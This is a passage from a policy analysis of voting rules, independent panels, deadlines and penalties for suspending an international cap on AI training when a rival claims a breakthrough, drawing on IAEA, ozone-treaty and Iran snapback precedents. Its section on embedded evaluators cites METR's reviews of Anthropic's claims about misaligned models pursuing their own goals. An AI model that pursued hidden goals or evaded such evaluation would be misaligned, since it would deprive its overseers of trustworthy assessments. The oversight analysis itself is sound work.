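Honest parties do best when the body only advises them. They can suspend on four votes when it reports a breakthrough and wait for five when it doesn't, which reduces the loss from 43 to 25. Requiring the body's agreement makes honest parties worse off, because it wrongly blocks a tenth of real emergencies. The requirement is useful for restraining parties that all want to train larger models. Suspending automatically when the body reports a breakthrough also stops parties from blocking suspension by refusing every claim, perhaps to protect the rival, but the body's mistakes then determine the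 outcome. If the body is right only 80% of the time, as a single party is, the loss rises from 130 to 260.

Requiring a finding also protects against capture of the body, an advantage the table leaves out. If the industry captures the body and it approves every claim, an automatic suspension loses 900, but honest parties voting under the requirement still lose only 43, because a false alarm suspends the agreement only if both the body and the voters get it wrong. Where the main fear is that the parties are too eager to suspend, a required finding is probably the best of the three options.

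### Formal and real authority

An agreement's text settles only who has the right to decide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call this right formal authority. They distinguish it from real authority, the effective control over a decision held by whoever has the information.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is worth doing. A superior who finds out makes her own choice. One who doesn't will accept an informed subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough, because choosing blindly could be disastrous. If the superior finds out with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate in effect decides with probability

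(1 − E) × e.

Suppose the seven parties can assess a rival themselves 30% of the time and an advisory body can do so 80% of the time. The body then makes 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the decisions in practice, although it has no formal power. Now suppose the body has the final say but can assess the rival without help only 10% of the time, while the invoking party has good intelligence 80% of the time. The invoking party then makes 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the decisions in practice, and the agreement is close to a self-judging clause.

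Aghion and Tirole also show that a subordinate has less reason to investigate if the superior often overrules the result. A panel whose findings the parties usually disregard will probably struggle to recruit good experts or to persuade an intelligence agency to share anything with it.

### Inspectors, a board and the Security Council

IAEA staff carry out nuclear inspections and report on them. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, votes on whether a country has broken its inspection agreement. The board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which alone can impose binding sanctions or authorise force.

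In May 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had not credibly explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in almost 20 years. Nineteen states voted in favour and three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against, while 11 abstained and two did not vote. The board put off reporting the matter to the Security Council.

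The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States followed nine days after that, as Scher and colleagues recount. Israel had prepared the attack for months, so the vote probably didn't cause it. The board had found a breach, while the attackers were acting on fear of a breakout. Within a week Grossi said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. In July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, so the inspectors lost much of their access.

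Under an AI agreement, the body's finding should state what the body has established and what it has not. Otherwise a government could use a finding that a laboratory failed to declare some chips to justify treating that laboratory as months from superintelligence.

The full procedure is also slow. The board had previously found Iran in breach in September 2005, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006.

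A powerful state can ignore a negative finding too. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He was right, but the United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later. No panel could stop a great power from training a larger model either. But a negative finding would make training above the cap an open breach of the agreement, and the other parties could respond to it as one.

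### Exemptions from the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol uses experts to help decide when a party may exceed a limit it has accepted, a question closer to that of a breakthrough exception. A country that wants to keep using methyl bromide, a soil fumigant that damages the ozone layer, must show that it has no workable substitute. A committee of experts assesses the request and recommends an amount, and the parties decide at their annual meeting.

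The experts have no vote, but few diplomats can judge whether Californian strawberry growers have an alternative to methyl bromide. The parties have therefore usually followed the committee's recommendations, which gives it considerable authority. It has less authority when a large country wants a large exemption. In November 2003 the parties failed to agree on exemptions for methyl bromide, of which the United States had requested by far the most, and they had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following March.

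Since 1997 the parties have also let a country facing an emergency use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide simply by notifying the treaty's secretariat. The secretariat and the expert panel assess the case afterwards and report to the next meeting. An AI agreement could copy this by letting a party exceed the cap by a small fixed amount on its own authority, while requiring a finding for anything larger. This would be riskier for AI, because a slightly larger training run might produce a dangerous model, while 20 extra tonnes of fumigant do very little harm.

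The ozone experts also have an easier job than an AI panel would, because the applicant has the evidence about its own farms and every reason to share it. In a breakthrough claim, the rival holds the most important evidence.

### A technical body under two governments

Scher and colleagues propose a halt with a Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, and an Executive Council above it. The council would start with only two members, the United States and China, whereas the related draft on the If Anyone Builds It website has a 15-state council.

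The technical body could order a pause in any training run that showed worrying capabilities. It could also authorise runs above the cap for purposes such as medical technology and safety evaluations, if the director-general deemed them safe. If "inaction poses a security risk", the director-general could change the computing thresholds immediately, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The draft doesn't limit this emergency power to lowering the thresholds, so read literally, it would let a director-general raise the cap because a rival had broken out, though people who want a halt almost certainly didn't intend that.

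The director-general would depend on the two governments in either direction, because the council decides by consensus and each member can veto any decision of the technical body. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement needs both countries to be viable and that a small council can adapt it quickly. They write that the council "emulates" the IAEA's board, but the resemblance is slight. In June 2025, a majority of the IAEA's board outvoted Russia and China to pass a resolution. China's vote alone would have defeated it on a two-member council acting by consensus.

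The two governments would have most of the real authority as well. The technical body would rely mainly on member states for intelligence, and it would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China unfiltered. If the United States claimed that a Chinese laboratory had made a breakthrough, it would have to supply the evidence itself, and China would veto the claim. The body could act only when both governments agreed, which in practice would limit it to breakthroughs made outside the United States and China.

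### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest thing to an independent body in today's AI industry is a team of embedded evaluators, which Amodei's September plan describes as outsiders with employee-like access. They are supposed to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

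Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began in October. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact sensitive information. METR may disclose that Anthropic required redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

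On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

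These arrangements give the evaluators a right to publish but no power to stop or permit anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Bank supervisors have much more power, because the law lets them order a bank to change its practices. Silicon Valley Bank still had 31 open supervisory warnings when it collapsed in 2023, about three times as many as comparable banks.

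METR has a presence in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if one claimed that the other had made a breakthrough, METR might be the only organisation that had seen inside both. But it could not simply show one company the other's secrets, and it would have trouble persuading anyone without revealing its evidence. This is a strong argument for giving an independent body's finding formal force, because the parties could then act on its conclusion without seeing the training methods behind it.

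### What a court would do with a request to lift restraint

Courts are more independent than evaluators in some respects, since litigants don't pay the judges and cannot dismiss them. Under a bill that Anthropic circulated privately in the US Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October 2026, the government could block an AI model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that this seemed to set an "enormously high bar". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the exchange and reports that Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

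The bill sets a test for imposing restraint. The same test could have opposite effects on a request to lift an existing restraint, depending on who has to meet it. If the invoking party must prove an imminent catastrophe, the exception will almost never apply, because a rival that is six months from automating its research is not an imminent danger in the ordinary sense. If the court instead requires the government to justify the cap, the government must prove that lifting it would cause an imminent catastrophe. It would usually fail, and the cap would end almost any time someone asked.

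Ordinary standards of proof also fit the problem poorly. If a court saw the evidence of all seven parties, a more-likely-than-not standard would work like the five-of-seven vote, and a 95% standard would work like the six-of-seven vote. Both would result in greater losses than the four-of-seven vote, which suits a 20% threshold.

American judges already have a better tool, the test for a preliminary injunction, which is an order that applies until the trial. In a 1986 dispute over the distribution of surgical staplers, Judge Richard Posner wrote that a court should grant the injunction if

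P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>.

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H<sub>p</sub> is the harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses the order, and H<sub>d</sub> is the harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it. Replacing P with p, H<sub>p</sub> with M and H<sub>d</sub> with F turns the formula into the condition pM > (1 − p)F that gives the threshold probability. An agreement or statute could instruct the court to apply it.

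Without such an instruction, a court would probably be stricter. In 2008, when environmental groups tried to limit the US Navy's use of sonar, the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. It also deferred to naval officers on what training the navy needed. A judge facing a claim about a Chinese laboratory would be tempted to defer to intelligence officials in the same way. If the judge did, those officials would in effect make the decision.

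Secret evidence makes this worse, because the court may hear only one side. The US court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents received more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012 and rejected 11. The number of rejections understates the court's scrutiny, since in one three-month period in 2013 it had the government make substantial changes to about a quarter of applications. Still, a court deciding on a breakthrough claim should appoint a lawyer with security clearance to argue against the claim.

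Judges can issue temporary orders within days, so speed is less of an obstacle than the years-long trade case between Ukraine and Russia might imply. But because training can't be undone, the hurried first hearing would in practice settle the dispute. A national court would also be of little use between states, because neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other's judges decide.

### Appointment, dismissal and capture

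A government that dislikes an independent body may find it easier to block appointments to it than to challenge its rulings. The WTO's Appellate Body, which reviewed trade panels' decisions, needed three members to hear a case, and every WTO member had to agree to each appointment. The United States began blocking appointments during the 2010s, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear an appeal. Either government on Scher and colleagues' council could keep the director-general's post vacant in the same way.

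States can also put pressure on an independent body by dismissing its head. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq under inspection. Members voted to dismiss him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. The rule required two thirds of the votes cast, so the abstentions did not count, and about a third of the members were able to remove him. An international tribunal did not rule the dismissal unlawful until 2003.

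Governments would be tempted to interfere with a breakthrough panel, since one appointment could decide whether a superpower's companies may train freely. Drafters can make it harder to empty the panel by blocking appointments if they let members stay in office until their successors arrive. They can make it harder to remove members by requiring the votes of two thirds of all parties for a dismissal. They should also fill the panel before anyone claims a breakthrough, because afterwards each side will know which candidates suit it.

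Capture is more gradual and harder to prevent with a voting rule. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that auditing rules would generally disqualify an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited.

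This objection is persuasive about authority, but less so about METR's honesty, given what METR has published about Anthropic. Still, few people understand frontier models well enough to judge a breakthrough, and most of them have worked for the companies, hope to, or have friends there. Money can compromise them too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, but that would not stop a company from buying the evaluator. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

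How an evaluator is chosen may matter as much as its finances. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that the law require frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder reports that Anthropic would add a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from shopping for the most lenient one. A restraint agreement needs the same protection, so neither the invoking party nor the rival should choose who assesses the claim. A simple solution would be to draw the assessors by lot from a list that all seven parties have approved.

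### How unsure an outsider can remain

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much doubt can remain even when a company cooperates. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

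Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable of such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR had much better access for two assessments it published on 5 November. These examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is closer to a breakthrough claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

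The evidence remained ambiguous even with better access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain about it. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

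If experts with this much access can find it only "plausible" that a willing company has crossed a threshold, they will rarely be able to establish that an unwilling rival has. A body that must decide whether a breakthrough has happened will often have to answer that nobody can tell. Where suspension requires a positive finding, that answer has the same effect as a no. The agreement should instead have the body estimate how probable the breakthrough is, and fix in advance the probability that counts as a positive finding. For the seven parties that figure is 20%, and the probability of something experts call plausible could well be higher.

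A rival outside the agreement is harder still to assess, because it has no duty to admit anyone. The body would depend on intelligence from the parties, mostly the invoking party. It needs the right to demand relevant evidence from all seven parties, including evidence against the claimed breakthrough, and it should invite the rival to reply.

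## Setting deadlines and the outcome if nobody decides

A panel may reach its deadline unable to tell whether a rival has made a breakthrough, and seven parties may reach theirs without agreeing. The cap then stays or lifts, depending on the default outcome the drafters chose. Any group that can block a decision can therefore secure that outcome.

Suppose it takes five of the seven parties to suspend the cap. Three parties can then keep it in place by staying away from the vote, which causes a missed emergency if the breakthrough is real. In a reversed vote, a claim takes effect unless enough members vote to stop it. If the cap lifts unless five parties vote to keep it, the same three parties can lift it by staying away, which causes a false alarm if there is no breakthrough.

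The table shows the loss over the usual 1,000 claims, 100 of which are true. It assumes that M = 4 and that each party's evidence is right 80% of the time.

| Rule | All seven vote on their evidence | Three parties never vote |
|---|---|---|
| Cap stays unless five vote to suspend it | 63 | 400 |
| Cap lifts unless five vote to keep it | 135 | 900 |
| Cap stays unless four vote to suspend it | 43 | 238 |
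| Cap lifts unless four vote to keep it | 43 | 532 |

Under a simple majority, the default makes no difference if all seven parties vote, because one side always has at least four votes. When five votes are required, reversing the default more than doubles the loss even among honest parties, and it adds 500 to the loss when three of them don't vote. Replacing an honest four-of-seven vote with an independent body whose finding automatically suspends the cap adds only 87 to the loss.

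In the table, keeping the cap is the better default only because nine claims in ten are false. If parties made claims only when their own evidence was positive, 260 of the 1,000 cases would reach the decider, and 80 of those would be true. If the decider then settled none of them, keeping the cap would cause 80 × 4 = 320 units of harm and lifting it would cause 180. But if the cap lifted by default whenever a claim failed to get five votes, a party with two friends willing to stay away could free itself with no evidence at all. If such claims brought the share of true ones below a fifth, lifting would again be the worse default.

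### The Iran deal's 30-day clock

The best-known reversed vote in arms control comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to bring the sanctions back if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could veto any new resolution. The Council's answer was a procedure in resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015):

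1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. If no member has proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on it within 30 days of the notification.
4. Unless the resolution passes, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

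Keeping the sanctions off required a resolution with nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. A Russian veto could not help Iran, because it could only block that resolution. The United States, Britain and France could each complain and then veto the resolution, so for them the procedure was close to a self-judging clause. Germany could also complain, but it had no veto.

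The clock applied to a breach, but a breakthrough raises the same voting problem. The complaining state could also stop the clock by telling the Council that the issue was resolved, which gave both sides a reason to bargain. Failing to settle would put the deal at risk, because Iran had stated in advance that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop observing it.

Resolution 2231 contained a second reversed vote that more closely resembles an exception to a cap. States applied for permission to take part in certain nuclear-related trade with Iran, and a commission of the deal's participants made a recommendation. The recommendation took effect unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days.

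### The American claim of 2020

The United States left the Iran deal on 8 May 2018. On 14 August 2020 it asked the Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran and lost, with two votes in favour, two against and 11 abstentions. Six days later it notified the Council of Iranian non-performance, which started a procedure that required no support from other members.

In *Letter dated 21 August 2020*, Craft (2020), the American ambassador to the UN, argued that the United States still had the right to complain under Resolution 2231. She wrote that the resolution named the United States among the "JCPOA participants" and did not require a participant to remain in the deal. She added that the drafters had known how to narrow the right to complain, because they gave it to a "participant State" and so excluded the European Union. A legal memorandum published by Just Security (2020) replied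 that the United States had explicitly ended its participation, as the other Council members and the deal's remaining participants had confirmed.

Thirteen of the Council's 15 members opposed the American claim. Indonesia, which held the presidency in August, declined to act on it, and so did Niger in September. The Council never voted on it. Craft's letter argued that the sanctions would return whether or not anyone proposed a resolution, and on 19 September the United States declared them back in force. Hardly any other government agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

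The American reading of the text was stronger than the response to it suggests. But the resolution gave nobody the authority to rule on that reading, so the question fell to the Council's rotating president, whose only task under the procedure was to propose a draft. An automatic deadline can't take effect unless the members agree that it has started.

An AI agreement should therefore specify who has standing to start the clock, and when a party loses it. A party that gives notice of withdrawal should clearly lose standing, but it is harder to decide whether a party that has broken the cap should. If standing depends on good behaviour, the accused rival can answer every claim by attacking the claimant's record, and the dispute about standing may outlast the emergency. It would be safer for each party to keep its standing until it gives notice of withdrawal or the agreement's own procedure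 finds it in breach. An official with no discretion could then check the claimant against a list of parties with standing and start the clock.

### The European claim of 2025

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, started the countdown on 28 August 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). This time the Council's president, South Korea, proposed the resolution. On 19 September only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted to keep the sanctions lifted. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that nine members voted against and that Guyana and South Korea abstained.

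The United Nations' official summary of the meeting, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, records another argument about standing. Russia saw "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to use the mechanism and called the three European states "chronic violators" of the deal. China pointed to "major discrepancies" within the Council over whether the three had validly invoked it, and blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal. Britain replied that the procedure required only a notification from a participant that believed Iran was not meeting its commitments.

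A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months, to 18 April 2026. Every member voted the same way as before, and the proposal failed by four votes to nine. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) quotes the Russian delegate as saying after the vote, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Iran's foreign minister called any revival of the sanctions "null and void". Britain insisted that every UN member had to comply with them from that weekend.

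Under the usual default, the Europeans would have needed a resolution to restore the sanctions. If the members had taken the same sides, the resolution would have won just the nine votes it needed, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. The same 15 governments, with the same evidence and opinions, would instead have left the sanctions lifted.

Britain had offered to support an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned seriously to negotiations. Within the 30 days, on 9 September, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo. But France complained that Iran still would not disclose where it kept 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

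The Europeans were also running out of time, because resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October and the procedure took 30 days. A party about to lose its right to make a claim has a reason to use it early, even if waiting another month would bring better evidence.

The procedure also revived six old resolutions whole, which brought back UN restrictions on Iran's trade in conventional arms. Those restrictions had expired in October 2020 and had no direct connection to Iran's nuclear programme, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) explains. A default that removes an entire AI cap because of one rival's progress in one field would be similarly indiscriminate.

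Mistakes would also be harder to correct in an AI agreement. The Security Council can lift sanctions, and a government that considers them void can keep trading, but training can't be undone. The parties therefore need to settle any dispute about standing before the default takes effect, ideally within the first few days.

### Reversed votes on inspections and fines

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a surprise inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless the convention's 41-member Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it, by a three-quarters majority of all its members, or 31 votes. The Council can stop it only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state takes part in the decision.

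A reversed vote suits inspections because a needless inspection does little harm. In the seven-party example, suppose that harm is 0.1 and a useful inspection prevents a missed emergency with a harm of 4. An inspection is then justified if the claim's chance of being true is above 0.1/(0.1 + 4), or about 2.4%. An ordinary claim, with a 10% chance, easily passes that threshold but falls short of the 20% needed to suspend the cap. The parties could sensibly let an inspection begin unless five of them object, while still requiring votes in favour before anyone trains a larger model.

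No state is known to have requested a surprise inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, so making a claim hard to block does not ensure that anyone will make it. Governments may fear looking foolish if inspectors find nothing, or facing a request in return.

The European Union's experience with fines shows a different weakness. Under a 2011 reform, when a euro country fails to act on an excessive budget deficit, the European Commission recommends a fine, which takes effect unless a qualified majority of the Council of the EU rejects it within 10 days. This rule was supposed to overcome governments' reluctance to vote for penalties they might one day face themselves.

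The first test came in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action on their deficits. Each faced a fine of up to 0.2% of its GDP. The Commission recommended fines of zero, and the Council let the recommendation stand. The reversed vote made a penalty easier to impose only if the Commission was willing to propose one. An AI panel whose recommendation takes effect unless the parties block it might avoid making the decision for similar political reasons.

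### Four months or twelve

Finke derives the four months' notice for leaving an agreement from the time it takes to build a data centre, the only thing the outsider in the representative case still lacks. Finke assumes that a training run at the cap needs roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. The fastest planned build for a frontier data centre of about a gigawatt is 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took around four. A member that gives four months' notice when construction begins would therefore be free of the cap by the time even the fastest builder had finished. Only about 28% of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements are four months or less.

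The calculation works if the members see construction begin. If they discover the site two months late, the outsider may finish two months before they can exceed the cap. A lower cap would also shorten the safe period, since a smaller data centre takes less time to build. Finke's estimate does not cover a rival that finds a better training method and runs it on chips it already has. Monitoring computing power could allow members to give longer notice, because they could see a build-up coming.

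Finke's four months let a state leave in time to compete, but the 12 months in MIRI's draft treaty are meant to prevent that, because the departing state must use them to give up or disable its AI chips. Under the text on the If Anyone Builds It website, departing states also acknowledge that their cooperation helps to avoid Protective Actions. Copying MIRI's 12 months would therefore defeat the purpose of an exception meant to let a state respond to a rival's breakthrough.

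### How far a rival could get during the wait

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time on METR's mostly software tasks at about 3.6 months. Over *t* months, the horizon therefore grows by a factor of

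2<sup>*t*/3.6</sup>.

For four months this is 2<sup>1.11</sup>, or about 2.2. The table also includes rivals that move at twice and half the speed of the trend.

| Delay | On METR's trend | Twice as fast | Half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Four months | 2.2-fold | 4.7-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Twelve months | 10-fold | 102-fold | 3.2-fold |

The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, a rival starting there would reach about 58 hours after four months and about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, after a year. A rival would advance little during a 30-day procedure, but a 12-month notice period would probably leave the members facing a much more capable rival.

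The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put growth over twelve months between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons themselves were much less certain.

Growth on these tasks may not match growth in useful research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of task length based on METR's trend with data on the work that models do inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the table, which shows only growth. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between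 June and October than the trend implies. If rivals' real research ability grows that slowly, longer deadlines are safer than the table suggests.

Restraint could also change the trend. METR measured it while companies were competing freely, buying more chips and using their models to build better ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of that acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. An agreement that limited such research could undo much of the acceleration for its members. A rival outside the agreement would face no such limit, but it might also slow down if it had been copying the members' models.

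Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving models even under a cap on computing power. The parties should therefore consider the gap between themselves and the rival, which grows more slowly than the rival's own ability. If the rival stays on METR's trend and the capped parties advance half as fast, the gap grows only 1.5-fold in four months, as in the table's last column. But a genuine breakthrough would take the rival off that trend, so the middle column is the more cautious guide for setting a deadline.

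The parties can also calculate how much delay a better decision justifies. Suspending on one party's signal produces a loss of 260. Waiting for a four-of-seven vote reduces that to 43, plus any harm the wait does in the roughly 97 real emergencies that the vote correctly identifies. The wait is worthwhile unless it does more than about 2.2 units of harm in each of them, which is over half the harm of missing the emergency. A thirty-day delay would have to be disastrous to do that much harm, even against a rival moving twice as fast as the trend.

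### Steps between yes and no

A decider that needs more time could grant a short provisional suspension, say 30 days, letting the invoking party exceed the cap while the investigation continues. But if the claim then fails, the party still has a partly trained model, and probably a good argument for finishing it. The agreement could require the party in that case to stop the run and leave the model in the inspectors' custody. It also has to specify what happens if the 30 days pass without a decision. If the permission continues, the drafters have created a reversed vote, perhaps unintentionally.

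Permission to prepare is safer. The invoking party may buy chips, put up buildings and collect data, but may not start a training run above the cap. If construction takes four months, preparing from the day of the claim could save most of that time, and a false alarm would not produce a new model. Suppose that mistaken preparation causes a loss of 0.1 and that preparing for a real breakthrough prevents a loss of 1, a quarter of M. Preparation is then justified if the claim's chance of being true is above 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%. Permission to prepare is therefore a reasonable default if the deadline passes without a decision.

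It still has a drawback that the figure of 0.1 may understate. A party with a finished data centre can break the cap almost overnight, and the other six may respond by building their own. Inspectors would need access to the new site from the start. Finke raises a related problem with agreements that end on a fixed date. Developers who expect the limits to lapse will spend the last months preparing, so the parties may have to restrict preparation too, which is harder to enforce.

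**Staged release** raises the cap in steps, much as Finke imagines a series of gradual increases when an agreement is working as planned. Suppose the first step does a quarter of the harm of a full suspension if the claim is false, and prevents half the harm if it is true. Its threshold is 0.25/(0.25 + 2), or about 11%. Moving to full suspension adds 0.75 of harm and prevents the other half, so the threshold for that second step is 0.75/(0.75 + 2), or about 27%. On the assumptions used for the 1938 case, a rival's refusal to answer questions raises the probability that the claim is true to 18%, which would justify only the first step. One party's positive signal puts the probability at 31%, which would justify both.

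These numbers depend on harm rising smoothly with computing power. If a dangerous capability appears just above the cap, the first increase causes most of the harm, and the parties would be better off waiting. They could reduce that risk by testing each new model before the next increase, but only if the agreement lets them refuse the increase when a model fails.

Automatic expiry makes restraint the default again. A suspension might end after four months unless five of the seven parties vote to renew it. Three parties could then end the suspension by refusing to renew it, but could no longer keep it going on their own. The period needs to be long enough for at least one useful training run, or the suspension gives the parties little protection against a real breakthrough. Too short a period may also encourage them to rush training and cut back on testing to finish in time. The agreement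 can reduce that pressure by setting a last date for starting a run and letting any run begun by then finish within the limit the decider approved.

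## Discouraging false alarms without silencing true ones

Voting rules and deadlines only deal with the claims parties choose to make. If a successful claim lets a party train larger models, parties will make more claims, and fewer than the one in ten assumed so far may be true. But a party may keep a true warning to itself if making a claim is risky or expensive.

### How a private gain changes the claim

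Suppose one party can suspend the cap on its own judgement, and release from the cap is worth 0.8 to it, perhaps because it could sell a better model. Assume, generously, that the party cares about the whole harm of a false alarm. After subtracting its gain, a false alarm costs it 0.2 instead of 1. Assume also that the 4 units of harm from a missed emergency already include anything that release would have been worth. The threshold formula then gives

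0.2 / (0.2 + 4) ≈ 4.8%,

compared with 20% for the group. The party's threshold is below the 10% starting probability, so it invokes the exception without any evidence. Over 1,000 such cases the group loses 900.

A negative signal would still change the party's mind, because it lowers the probability to 2.7%, below even this party's threshold. But the party has little reason to check a signal before invoking the exception. Checking reduces its own expected loss per case by 0.064, from 0.18 to 0.116, and reduces the group's by 0.64, ten times as much. If release were worth 0.9 to the party, it would invoke the exception even after a negative signal.

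### How large a penalty should be

Now suppose the party pays a penalty *k* whenever a review finds that its alarm was false. A false alarm then costs it 0.2 + *k*, and it invokes the exception if

(1 − p)(0.2 + *k*) < 4p.

Dividing by 1 − p gives

0.2 + *k* < 4 × p/(1 − p).

The fraction on the right is the odds that the breakthrough is real. They are 1/9 without evidence and 4/9 after one positive signal, so the limits are:

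- without evidence, the party invokes if *k* < 4 × 1/9 − 0.2 ≈ 0.24
- with one positive signal, it invokes if *k* < 4 × 4/9 − 0.2 ≈ 1.58

| Penalty | What the party does | Group's loss over 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Invokes without evidence | 900 |
| Between 0.24 and 1.58 | Invokes only on a positive signal | 260 |
| Above 1.58 | Stays silent even with a positive signal | 400 |

A penalty of 0.8 exactly cancels the party's gain and restores the 20% threshold. Drafters won't know how much release is worth to each party, but they don't need a precise figure. Replacing 0.2 in the formula with 1 minus the gain shows that a penalty of 0.8 works for any gain between about 0.02 and 1.36.

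As the penalty rises, the parties with the least to gain from release stop giving warnings first. At a penalty of 1, any party that gains less than about 0.22 from release will withhold a good warning. This is a serious drawback because the others should most readily believe a party with nothing to gain from release.

The two limits also assume that the review is always right. If it detects only half of all false alarms and never mistakes a true one for false, both limits double. If it is right 80% of the time for both true and false alarms, the limits move only slightly, to about 0.3 and 1.8.

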